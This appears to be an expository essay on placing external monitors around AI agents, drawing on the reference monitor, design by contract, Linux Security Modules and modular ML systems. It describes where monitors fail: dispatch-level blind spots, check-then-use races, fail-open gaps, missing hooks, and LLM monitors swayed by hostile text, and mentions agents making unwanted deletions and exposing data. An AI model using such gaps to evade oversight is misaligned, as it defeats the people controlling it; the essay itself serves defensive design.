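# Interfaces between learned agents and external monitors

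## Agents, monitors and hooks

An AI agent is a learned model, today usually a large language model, together with the ordinary software that lets it do things such as run commands, edit files, send messages and pay bills. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, assembles what the model reads and turns some of what it writes into actions. A monitor is a separate component outside the model that observes this activity and may intervene in it.

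Operating systems have had monitors of this kind for half a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. The new part is the learned model on the other side of the interface. A designer can fix the message format and the possible effects, but it is much less clear that anyone can write down in advance what the model will do.

Agents have meanwhile gained more power to act. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. One response is to restrict agents beforehand by giving them few permissions and running them in a sandbox (a closed-off environment). Srikumar and Nguyen reply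 that restrictions only cover the failures somebody predicted. But restriction and monitoring overlap more than this suggests, since a monitor that refuses actions also restricts the agent, one action at a time.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small shop has an agent that answers customers' email. The agent has three tools, which search the order database, read files and send mail. A customer writes to ask where her parcel is.

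*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would work in much the same way. The harness first assembles the input, which consists of standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, and the conversation so far. Each tool definition is a short structured record with a name, a description and a list of parameters. For example, Codex's tool for running shell commands takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, but only the command is required.

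The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run a named tool with given arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier as the request, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times in one turn. In the shop, the model requests a search for the order, reads the result, requests an email to the customer, reads the confirmation, and finishes with a note that it has replied.

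The model never contacts the mail server directly. The email always exists first as a proposal in the harness, so an external monitor can check it before it is sent.

After that moment, the harness's level of control varies. Codex inserts a message into the model's input describing which folders it may write to and when it should ask permission, but only the sandbox enforces the limits, and it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside services into agents, run outside that sandbox and must supply their own guardrails.

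### Hooks, policies and verdicts

A hook is a defined point in the harness or the operating system where outside code runs and receives data about what is happening. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual places in an agent's loop: before an action, after its result comes back, and before the agent finishes. At a hook before the email tool, the shop's monitor would receive the recipient, subject and text. At a hook after the database search, it would receive the order record before it reaches the model. A harness can also offer an earlier hook, before the assembled input goes to the model.

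At each hook, the monitor returns a verdict, typically allow, deny or ask a person. The rules that determine the verdict are the policy. Designers keep the policy separate from the mechanism that enforces it, so that the shop can change who may receive mail without rewriting the harness.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a compact formal definition. A monitor consists of an initial state μ₀ and two functions:

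- *mdecide* : Σ → Tool → Val* → Resp × Σ
- *mnext* : Σ → Lab → Σ

Here Σ is the set of states the monitor can be in. The decision function takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The update function changes the state after each step of the agent, using a label that describes the step. In the paper's example, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use, and reading untrusted material removes some of them. The shop's monitor could withdraw the file-reading tool as soon as the agent opens a stranger's message.

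The state matters because the same request can be harmless at one moment and harmful at another. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor has to allow the first and deny the second. Tether, a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, does this by giving each file a sensitivity label and carrying the label with the contents whenever they move.

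A monitor can record or advise instead of issuing verdicts. Recording leaves the agent undisturbed but stops nothing, and Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank logging every model call and tool call of its agents would find the cost of keeping and processing the records impractical. Lu and colleagues built an advisory system that aims at reliability and intervenes more to guide the agent than to guard against it. The system follows the agent through a written procedure, gives suggestions and warnings at each step, and prompts the agent to re-plan when it strays. Over 15 procedures, this raised the rate of successful tasks by 24.1% on average.

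### Before the action or after it

A check that runs before an action has to infer the consequences from the request. This is fairly easy for the email tool, because the recipient is one of the arguments. It can be very hard for a shell command, because a single line may start a program that opens files and network connections that don't appear in the line. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls sees only the actions an agent declares, whereas one at the boundary of the machine sees whatever crosses it.

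A check that runs after an action has better information than one that runs before, but it can do less about the action. Once an agent has sent an email, a monitor can do little more than raise an alarm.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic only if the policy permits everything observed so far. The records do not show exactly which data went where, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that information passed between them. This cautious assumption causes some false alarms. Tether blocked 2.3% of benign runs on one benchmark of coding agents and 5.0% on another.

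*Kairos* separates changes to stored state, which a system can stage and then discard, from effects on outside parties, which the system can only delay or block. The shop's agent can draft any number of replies in a disposable folder, but a reply must be checked before the agent sends it.

### The reference monitor

The standard requirements for such a check come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried that a legitimate user might run hostile programs, which keeping outsiders out would not prevent. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what it may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side,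 files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise a hostile program can alter it. It must always run, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, or nobody can know that the other two conditions hold.

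He then applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system switched that confinement off whenever it ran on a user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the conditions either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

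*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access to every object pass through the check. The requirement covers normal operation, start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of reusing the results of earlier checks. For example, if the shop's owner once clicked "always allow mail to this address" and the address later changes hands, the saved answer is wrong and the monitor has to drop it.

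Sistla and colleagues apply Anderson's idea directly to agents, with the model in place of the hostile program. They say a user of Tether must trust the operating-system kernel, the tracing layer, the file-system layer, the network proxy, the code that infers actions from system calls, and the proof checker, compiler and runtime of Lean, the language in which they write policies. They prove properties of the policy engine, which is a small part of that list. The kernel alone is far larger than the system Anderson rejected. Designers still aim to meet his size condition for the part that makes decisions, but they have more or less dropped it for everything underneath.

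Many harnesses instead abandon the size condition and use a second language model as the monitor. Unlike a table of permissions, this model can consider what an action is for. But it supports no formal guarantee, as Sistla and colleagues argue, because its answers are probabilistic and hostile text can influence them.

A monitor is fail-open if actions go ahead when it crashes or does not answer in time, and fail-closed if they stop. The main argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on access control, though they did not use these terms. They recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices. A mistake in a system that allows access unless a rule forbids it may go unnoticed in normal use. However, an agent with a fail-closed monitor stops whenever the monitor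 is down. For the shop, that means late replies. For an agent steering a moving vehicle, stopping suddenly may be more dangerous than continuing without the monitor.

### Contracts

A reference monitor enforces rules, but somebody still has to decide what the agent and its surroundings may expect of each other. Software engineers approach this through information hiding, which means designing each module to hide a decision that is likely to change behind an interface that is unlikely to change. David Parnas argued for this in the 1970s with ordinary programs in mind, but the shop benefits in the same way. It can replace its mail server, or even its model, and keep its monitor, as long as the format and meaning of tool calls stay the same.

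The interface then has to specify everything each side may rely on. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, calls such a specification a contract and gives the example of a Paris courier. The customer must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition when the call begins, and the supplier must satisfy the postcondition when the call returns. Meyer adds the invariant, which must hold when an object is created and before and after every operation available to outside callers, though an operation may break it temporarily while it runs.

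For the shop's email tool, a precondition might be that the order exists and has a customer address. A postcondition might be that the message has gone to that address and a copy is in the archive. An invariant might be that every customer in the records has exactly one current address.

Under a contract, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the supplier. If the precondition fails, the supplier has no obligations. Meyer therefore argued that each condition should be one party's responsibility. He opposed the habit of checking everything on both sides "just in case" because he thought it added complexity and led to more bugs.

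That advice doesn't fit agents well. Meyer's contracts are designed for honest parties whose programmers can fix their mistakes, and Anderson's monitor is designed for hostile programs. When a learned model makes a bad call, the caller is still at fault under the contract, but there is no faulty line of code to correct. So the monitor, as a third party, checks the precondition on every call, which is the sort of redundancy Meyer wanted to remove. Meyer also noticed a problem with concurrent programs that also affects monitors: a condition can be true at the check and false by the time the call runs, because another program has acted in between.

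### Format, effects and behaviour

A contract for an agent can govern very different things, and much confusion comes from treating a guarantee about one as a guarantee about another.

It can govern the format of messages. The shop's email tool might require an address in the recipient field, text in the body, and a result that includes the request's identifier. Ordinary code can check all of this, but an email that passes these checks can still go to the wrong person.

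A monitor can restrict the effects an agent is allowed to have. For example, the agent may write only to the customer named on the order, attach nothing from the payroll folder, and send at most fifty messages a day. Given complete mediation, the monitor can enforce these rules whatever the model produces, but it can apply only the rules it has to the facts it receives. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for such policies, notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy, and that if someone has tampered with the address directory, the monitor may follow its lookup rule correctly and approve the wrong address. The policy's author must also decide what counts toward the daily limit. In *Agenra*, a permitted attempt uses up quota even though the tool may then fail and leave the outcome unknown.

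A contract can instead govern the model's behaviour, which is what the shop cares about. The reply should be true, should answer what the customer asked, and should not offer a refund the shop does not give. Meyer wrote his conditions as expressions that a computer evaluates to true or false, and nobody has such an expression for "answers the customer's question". The hard question is whether anyone could produce one for a learned model.

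Experiments show the gap between effects and behaviour. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that a file-managing agent behind an external monitor deleted no files outside the permitted scope in 1,350 trials, but made unwanted deletions inside it in 31 of 42 trials of another kind. The first result follows from how the monitor's check works, so it shows that the code is correct but is little evidence of robustness elsewhere. Tether's headline result is also limited by scope. Tether blocked every in-scope attack in its tests, but Sistla and colleagues exclude, among other things, attacks that break no rule about where data may flow. They hold that no formal guardrail could prevent those attacks without making the agent less useful.

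### Four questions for any monitor

Designs differ in what the monitor sees, what it can stop, what must be trusted, and what happens when the monitor fails.

A monitor at the hook before the shop's email tool receives the recipient and the text, but perhaps nothing about how the model arrived at them. It can stop a message to an unknown recipient, but it has no rule that would catch a false message that is polite and correctly addressed. The shop has to trust that the harness calls the hook every time, that the directory holds the right addresses, and that whoever wrote the policy anticipated the cases that come up. If the monitor crashes on a Saturday night, a fail-closed design leaves customers waiting until Monday, while a fail-open design keeps sending unchecked email.

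## Precedents in conventional software

The shop's monitor can only be as good as the interface that reports the agent's actions to it. Two older cases show how designers of ordinary software chose what an interface should reveal. One is a small indexing program that David Parnas used to argue for information hiding. The other is Linux Security Modules, a set of hooks inside the Linux operating system that lets very different security policies run on the same code.

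### Parnas's index program

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing up one program. The program produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index, which lets a reader find a title under any of its words. It takes a list of lines, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The line "late parcel refund" also appears as "parcel refund late" and "refund late parcel". Parnas thought a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but he treated it as if it were a large project.

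His conventional design follows the flowchart. An input module reads the lines and packs their characters into memory, four to a machine word. A circular-shift module builds a table of where each shift begins, an alphabetizer sorts the table, and an output module prints the result. A master control module runs the others in turn. The modules communicate through tables in memory, so the author of each module has to know how those tables are laid out.

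Parnas's alternative design adds a line-storage module, the only module that accesses the stored characters directly. The other modules call its functions, such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns the c-th character of the w-th word of line r. The circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifts, whether or not it stores them. The alphabetizer offers ITH(i), which returns the index of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order.

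Parnas then listed five design decisions that somebody might later want to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the flowchart design | Modules affected in the alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | Every module | Line storage |
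| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | Circular shift, alphabetizer, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

The two designs might even produce identical machine code, but they differ in how they divide the work and in what each programmer has to know about the others' work. Parnas concluded that designers should begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each one to a single module that hides it from the rest.

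Parnas's evidence is one small program and an argument about it. He didn't time anyone making the changes, and he called his view that the alternative design was easier to understand subjective. He also admitted that the program may run much less efficiently if every access to a character is an ordinary function call, so he proposed tools that would insert the code directly where it was needed.

He also found a mistake in his own design. His specification of the circular shifter fixed the order of the shifts, although the other modules only needed each shift to appear once and be traceable to its original line. This unnecessary requirement ruled out a shifter that produced its output already in alphabetical order. An interface can therefore reveal too much even when it hides all the storage details.

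### What a harness should hide from its monitor

A programmer who drew a flowchart of the shop's agent might put the monitor between two steps of the loop, where it would search the model's raw output for the words that introduce an email request. If the shop later switched to a model that writes its requests differently, the search would find nothing, and the monitor would let every email through without reporting an error.

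Under Parnas's approach, the shop would first list what is likely to change: the model version, the prompt layout, the model's tool-call syntax, how the harness shortens long conversations, and the mail server. The monitor should depend on none of these. The harness should translate each request into a stable form before calling the hook, so that a new model requires changing the translation but not the policy.

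The monitor needs to know the action, its arguments, and whose authority the agent is acting on. Authority is easy to leave out. For example, a call to Codex's shell tool has no field for who wanted the command run. For the shop, forwarding an order record may be routine if the owner asked for it, but a serious problem if the idea came from a stranger's email. The harness can give the monitor a record of who started the session and what the model has read since, but it can't reliably identify which of those inputs led to the request.

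Parnas's mistake with the shifts has a counterpart here. If the harness guarantees that tool calls arrive one at a time, policy authors will rely on that, and the shop won't be able to run two searches at once without reviewing every policy. It's better to guarantee only that each call has an identifier and reaches the hook before it runs.

But Parnas was writing about modules that use each other's services, and he wanted interfaces to reveal as little as possible. A module that checks another needs more information, such as which files a shell command will open. The designers of Linux Security Modules faced this problem and gave the monitor considerable access to the kernel's internals.

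### A file access in Linux

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls programs' access to files, memory and devices. Around 2001, the Linux kernel mostly relied on the traditional Unix rules, which let a file's owner decide who may use it and let a "root" user override the restrictions. Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002), in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, point out that owners can give away access by accident and that many different programs run as root. Several groups had written stricter systems, but each required its own modified kernel.

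The US National Security Agency presented one of these systems, Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), at a meeting of kernel developers in 2001. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, seemed to accept the need for such a system but did not want to choose one. *Linux Security Module Framework* attributes his reluctance partly to the number of competing projects and partly to his lack of expertise in sophisticated security policy. He asked for a general framework in which changing the security model would only require loading a different module.

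*Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting framework, usually known as LSM. At each hook, the policy module decides whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object. The subject, operation and object are close to the three facts the shop's monitor needs, with the subject in place of authority.

Suppose the shop's agent uses its file-reading tool to open an order record. On a Linux machine with LSM, the following happens:

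1. The tool asks the kernel to open the file and supplies the file's name.
2. The kernel works through the name one directory at a time, checking permissions as it goes, until it finds the inode, its internal record of the file.
3. The kernel looks for errors and applies the traditional permission rules. If the request fails here, the kernel returns an error and does not consult the policy module.
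4. Just before it would access the inode, the kernel calls the hook. The hook is a function in the policy module, and it receives the kernel's own record of the object.
5. The policy module allows or denies the access. If it denies the access, the tool receives an error code and the file stays closed.

The policy module often needs a label on the file, such as "confidential", to make its decision. LSM adds a field to the kernel's records of processes, files, network packets and other objects, and the module can store any data there. The kernel keeps this data with the record but does not interpret it.

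Some operations have one hook that runs before them and another that runs after. When a program creates a directory, the first hook receives the parent directory, the new name and the requested permissions, and the module can refuse the operation. The second hook lets the module label the new directory, but it cannot undo the creation. The two hooks resemble the decision function and the update function in the formal definition of a monitor. Wright and colleagues could not use the kernel's existing general permission check in place of the first hook, because that check does not receive the new directory's name or the exact type of operation.

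### Why the project did not wrap system calls

The system call interface was an easier place to put the monitor. A module could intercept system calls by overwriting entries in a table, without changing the kernel's source code. Every request from a program enters the kernel as a system call, so complete mediation would also be easier to establish.

Wright and colleagues rejected this option mainly because a wrapper checks the request before the kernel has looked up what it refers to. The wrapper looks up a file name and approves the file, but the name may refer to a different file by the time the kernel looks it up again. Meyer's warning about conditions that become false between the check and the call applies here. The wrapper also repeats work that the kernel does anyway, and it may lack the context that a policy requires. A hook placed after the kernel's lookup avoids these problems because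 the policy module checks the same object that the kernel is about to use.

A monitor placed where a harness dispatches tool calls has much the same problem as the wrapper, because it judges names and strings that a tool will interpret later. System-call monitors for AI agents have the same problem at the operating-system level.

### Mechanism and policy

In LSM, the kernel determines when to call the policy module and what happens after a refusal, and the module determines what to refuse. At startup, a table of hooks points to default functions that apply the traditional root-user rules. A policy module replaces these entries with its own functions when it registers, and removing the module restores the defaults.

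This arrangement let very different policies use the same hooks. SELinux can confine each process to the privileges it needs. Another module assigns processes to "domains" and files to "types", and restricts access between them. A third was under development to stop programs from following malicious file links. An embedded device could leave out features it didn't need.

However, the mechanism limits which policies are possible. Most LSM hooks are restrictive, meaning that a module can refuse an access the kernel would have allowed but can't allow one the kernel has refused. Wright and colleagues wanted to move all the access rules into modules, but the kernel's existing rules were mixed up with its error handling, and removing them would almost certainly have introduced security bugs. The restrictive design makes it harder for a faulty module to grant access by mistake. It also leaves gaps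 in what the module can record, because the module never receives requests the kernel has already refused.

Combining two policies is harder because they might conflict, as when a shop uses one monitor for privacy and another for spending. Wright and colleagues cite earlier work showing that no general method for combining security policies is practical. They therefore gave the first module loaded control over whether to call the others and how to combine their results.

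They also require a great deal of trust in whoever writes the module, which runs with the full powers of the kernel and can read or alter any of the kernel's memory. Wright and colleagues thought further safety checks on modules were superfluous, because a system already depends on its security policy. This argument is convincing for bad verdicts, which confinement would not prevent, but less so for programming errors, since a confined module that crashed would not corrupt the rest of the kernel.

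The hooks themselves added little overhead. Compiling the Linux kernel, a standard test of speed, took at most 0.3% longer with LSM. A web server accepted 5–7% fewer connections per second, mostly because of the network filtering hooks. With SELinux loaded, it accepted about 16% fewer on a single-processor kernel and 21% fewer on a multiprocessor one, so the policy added considerably more overhead than the hooks.

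### Finding missing hooks

The LSM project moved the checks inside the kernel and so gave up the single boundary that all requests cross. Jaeger and colleagues counted 216 hooks in version 2.4.16, calling 153 different functions. Developers had placed the hooks by hand. A missing hook causes no visible failure, because the kernel carries on under its ordinary rules. In this respect the design is fail-open, whatever the policy module does when called. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) describe in-kernel checks as safer and faster than wrapping system calls, but harder to verify.

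In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger looked for missing hooks by analyzing the kernel's source code without running it. They used CQUAL, which lets programmers add their own labels to variable types, to label variables "checked" or "unchecked". A variable that refers to a file, process, network socket or similar object starts as unchecked and becomes checked by passing through a hook. Functions that read or change the object's contents accept only checked variables. CQUAL reports a type error wherever a chain of function calls could carry an unchecked variable to one of those functions.

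The kernel was too large to label by hand, so they automated most of the labeling with a modified compiler and scripts. They also showed how to require particular checks. For example, deleting a file from a directory requires permission to pass through the directory, to write to it, and to remove the file. A variable that has passed only one of these checks should still cause an error.

Zhang and colleagues ran the basic analysis on four parts of Linux 2.4.9 and got 524 type errors, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that only initialised an object or counted how many programs were using it. Excluding these functions reduced the total to 126.

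Some of the remaining errors were real problems. In the code for locking files, the kernel checked a file and then looked it up again before acting, so the check and the lock could apply to different files. Zhang and colleagues showed that this could be exploited, and later kernels included a fix. The project had avoided wrapping system calls because of the same kind of mismatch. Placing a hook inside the kernel prevents it only if the code then uses the object it checked.

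Other cases depended on what the policy was supposed to mean. A program that has mapped a file into its memory can keep reading the file after its security settings change, even though ordinary reads pass through a hook each time. The LSM developers replied that the check on each read was optional, and they documented the inconsistency. The kernel also performs some operations without a request from a program. When a program crashes, for instance, the kernel checks the creation of the file that records the program's memory but not the later writes to it.

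Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find so few exploitable errors, but their method could miss some. They left out global variables, which account for under 2% of the relevant objects, and their tool could wrongly treat a variable as checked after the program had assigned it a new object. They also assumed that programs could reach the kernel's sensitive data only through the types of object on their list.

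Testing a running kernel found more. Jaeger and colleagues recorded which checks the kernel made on each object during system calls and looked for inconsistencies, assuming that most hooks were already correct. They found five significant anomalies, four of which developers confirmed as bugs and fixed. In one, the kernel made a check when a program changed the owner recorded for an open file one way, but skipped it when a program cleared the owner another way. This kind of testing covers only the operations that the test programs perform, and ordinary programs would probably not have revealed the file-locking bug.

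Such results also go out of date. Jaeger and colleagues note that a later change to the kernel can open a new path to an operation that a hook used to guard. They suggest repeating the source-code analysis with every kernel build, which would add about ten minutes to each one. The shop has a similar problem if a programmer adds a refund tool and forgets to make it call the monitor.

### How stable the hooks have been

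LSM's general design has lasted, but its hooks have never been a fixed interface. The 2002 version let an administrator load a policy module into a running kernel. By October 2007, developers were arguing about a change to a static interface, in which policy modules would be compiled into the kernel. In that discussion, Kroah-Hartman (2007), one of LSM's original designers, wrote that he was listing all known modules and drivers kept outside the main kernel source so that he could help add them to it.

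Ten years later, a developer argued on the mailing list that the kernel would inevitably have to allow loadable security modules again, because it could never accept all of them into its own source tree. Morris (2017), another of the original designers, disagreed: "The LSM API only caters to in-tree users." According to a message in *LSM stacking in next for 6.1?*, a 2022 discussion, four of 13 proposed security modules had made it into the tree.

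Linux developers have a rule against breaking programs that run on the kernel, but it doesn't protect the hooks. Moore (2025), in *LSM deprecation / removal policies*, drafted guidance that allows developers to consider removing an unused hook after weighing the burden of keeping it against the difficulty of restoring it. Someone objected that people who maintain policies outside the kernel would have no say in such changes. Moore answered that this was true of all code kept outside the kernel and that his view had not changed.

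Parnas's paper helps explain the instability. He advised designers to hide the formats of an operating system's internal records, because those formats change often and changing them becomes very difficult when other modules depend on them. LSM hides the policy from the kernel, but its hooks pass the kernel's internal records to the policy module, which gives the module precise information but ties it to the kernel's current design. The Linux developers can accept this because they keep the kernel and the accepted modules together and can change both at once. A company that sells a monitor for other companies' agents usually can't do that, so it has a stronger reason to prefer a small and stable set of messages, even if they give the monitor less information.

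### Known operations with fixed meanings

Both precedents rely on someone being able to list the relevant operations and specify what each one does. ITH(i) has a correct answer for every valid i, so Parnas could replace one alphabetizer with another without changing the output module. Creating a directory has the same effect whichever program does it. Zhang and colleagues could look for missing checks because they knew how to specify which types of object needed protection and what counted as using them.

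The shop's harness meets part of this condition, since its mail tool always sends mail. But the operation and the type of argument are the same whether the reply is true or false. A new model may also write tool calls in exactly the old format but use them at different times and for different purposes, so the shop can infer much less from compatibility at the interface than Parnas could.

Kriens and Verbelen (2019), in *What Machine Learning can learn from Software Modularity*, tried to apply the practices of conventional software to learned models by attaching a machine-readable description to each one. Their example describes a model that accepts 28-by-28-pixel images, returns one of ten digits, and was trained on a particular collection of handwritten numerals. Software can use the description to choose a suitable model for a program. They also observed that learned models, unlike nearly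 all other software modules, do not validate their inputs or outputs. If an image has the right dimensions but its pixel values are scaled wrongly, the model will still return a digit, and software cannot tell from the description whether that digit is correct.

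## Why a learned component resists a contract

Almost every image given to the digit model that Kriens and Verbelen describe has a right answer, because people mostly agree about which digit somebody wrote. Engineers also use learned models for tasks where people often disagree about the right answer, such as writing captions for photographs. Two groups of researchers have used the same captioning system to show what can go wrong when engineers connect several learned models through well-defined interfaces.

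### Three models and two bad captions

The system takes a photograph and produces a one-sentence description. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, describe its three models, each trained separately. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, write out the interfaces as types, much as a programmer would for ordinary functions:

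| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detector | An image | A list of words, each with a confidence score |
| Language model | The list of words and scores | 500 sentences, each with a likelihood |
| Caption ranker | The image and the 500 sentences | One sentence |

The detector's vocabulary is limited to the 1,000 most common words in its training captions. The language model never receives the image, so it can evaluate only whether a sentence sounds like a normal caption. The design seems to have the advantages that Parnas wanted from modules, since a team can replace the detector without changing the other two models.

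The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an odd sentence around the word and placed the sentence 108th out of 500, and the ranker then chose it despite the doubtful word. All three models contributed to the mistake, but none of them broke its interface. A detector may report a doubtful word with a low score, and the types don't specify a score below which the ranker should reject the word.

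In another case, the photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The picture contained a keyboard but no computer. Nushi and colleagues corrected the detector's list by removing "computer" and giving full confidence to the words that belonged there. The corrected list led to a worse caption, which described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Kästner and colleagues think the higher score for "glasses" probably favoured sentences that mentioned glasses, and the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

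Nushi and colleagues also measured how corrections affected the whole system. They paid crowdworkers to rate the captions of 1,000 images. In other tasks, workers corrected the output of a single model, and the researchers then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output.

| What the workers corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
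| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, everything | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped, and correcting everything helped a great deal. Correcting the activities alone made the results slightly worse, by seven images in 1,000. The drop could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found a mechanism for it. When given the right verb, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". The system's designers had also wrongly expected improving the detector to matter more than improving the ranker.

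### Right and wrong in a tax program

Kästner and colleagues compare the captioning system with a program that calculates taxes. The tax program also has three parts, which compute the adjusted gross income, compute the deductions, and write the tax return. Two of the parts take data and return a whole number, so the program's types are even less informative than those of the captioning system, but tax law determines which number is correct.

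Suppose the deductions on a tax return are wrong because the income figure was wrong. The deductions module correctly processed the number it received, so the fault lies with the income module. Fixing that module may expose another bug that the first one had hidden, and the return could even end up further from the truth if the two errors had partly cancelled out. But the second bug was already there, and the specification shows which module contains it. Nobody can locate a fault this way in the teddy bear, because no rule establishes what the language model should have written.

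A specification in this sense settles, for any input, whether an output is correct. Kästner and colleagues argue that engineers use machine learning for captions because they lack such a specification. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) had made the same point from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, where they wrote that engineers need machine learning when they cannot express the desired behaviour in code without outside data. On this view, better documentation won't supply the missing specification. A team that could write down what makes a caption good would have much less need to train a model on examples.

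The argument is a little too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. For example, a model that writes programs may work on a task with a complete set of tests. In the shop, ordinary code can check that a refund equals the amount the customer paid, even though a learned model decided to offer it. The argument holds for checking whether the reply answered the customer's question, which is closer to the captioning task.

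### Why accuracy does not fill the gap

Without a specification, engineers measure how often a model is right on a set of test examples. The resulting accuracy figure for a component *f* has the form "for inputs drawn from a distribution *D*, *f(x)* is right 90% of the time", whereas one of Meyer's contracts has the form "for every input *x* that satisfies *P*, the output *f(x)* satisfies *Q*".

Contracts of the first form chain together. If the output condition of one part implies the input condition of the next, the two parts will work together, and nobody needs to look inside them. Accuracy figures don't chain. Suppose the shop uses one model to sort emails by topic and another to write replies, each right 90% of the time, and a good reply requires both to be right. The share of good replies could be from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the models fail on the same emails. Even this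 range assumes that the second model stays 90% accurate on emails sorted by the first, which it may not if its developers tested it on emails sorted by people.

As with the shop's emails, a correct type doesn't show that the content is right. Some later work puts probabilities into the contract, but someone still has to specify which inputs the probability refers to.

### Entanglement

Sculley and colleagues called the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes all its input signals, so if the typical values of one signal change, retraining may alter the weight the model gives to every other signal. The same applies to training settings, the choice of data, and almost anything else an engineer might adjust.

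Entanglement also spreads between models. A team that has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one may train a small second model to correct the first model's output. This is quick, but the second model learns the first one's particular mistakes, so its corrections become wrong if somebody fixes those mistakes. After a few layers of corrections, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, and Sculley and colleagues call the result an improvement deadlock.

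They also warn about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. A monitor can easily become one. If the shop's owner buys a monitor that reads the agent's logs, the team that runs the agent may not know that changing how the model phrases its notes will affect the monitor.

### Improvements that make a system worse

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining everything downstream after each change isn't always enough to deal with entanglement. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves one model on its own test but makes a model that depends on it worse, even after engineers retrain the dependent model.

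Take an upstream model *v* whose output goes into a downstream model *w*. Write *w∘v* for the combination and ℓ for the downstream error. Let *w\** be the best possible solution to the downstream task, *w†* the best possible model that has to work with *v*'s output, and *w‡* the best model of the particular kind the engineers have chosen to train. The system's excess error then splits into three parts:

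E[ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w\*)] = E[ℓ(w†∘v) − ℓ(w\*)] + E[ℓ(w‡∘v) − ℓ(w†∘v)] + E[ℓ(w∘v) − ℓ(w‡∘v)]

- The upstream error (the first term on the right) is the loss from having to rely on *v*. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs might do so by representing all dogs alike, which would ruin a downstream model that identifies breeds.
- The downstream approximation error (the middle term) arises when the chosen kind of model is too simple. The new output may be more accurate but require a curved boundary between two classes, when the downstream model can only draw straight ones.
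- The downstream estimation error (the last term) comes from limited training. The new output may call for a more complicated downstream model than the available examples can pin down.

An update can reduce *v*'s own error and still increase any of these. If the downstream model depends on two upstream models, there can also be what Wu and colleagues call compatibility error. The two upstream models may make opposite mistakes that cancel out, so correcting one model leaves the other's mistakes no longer offset.

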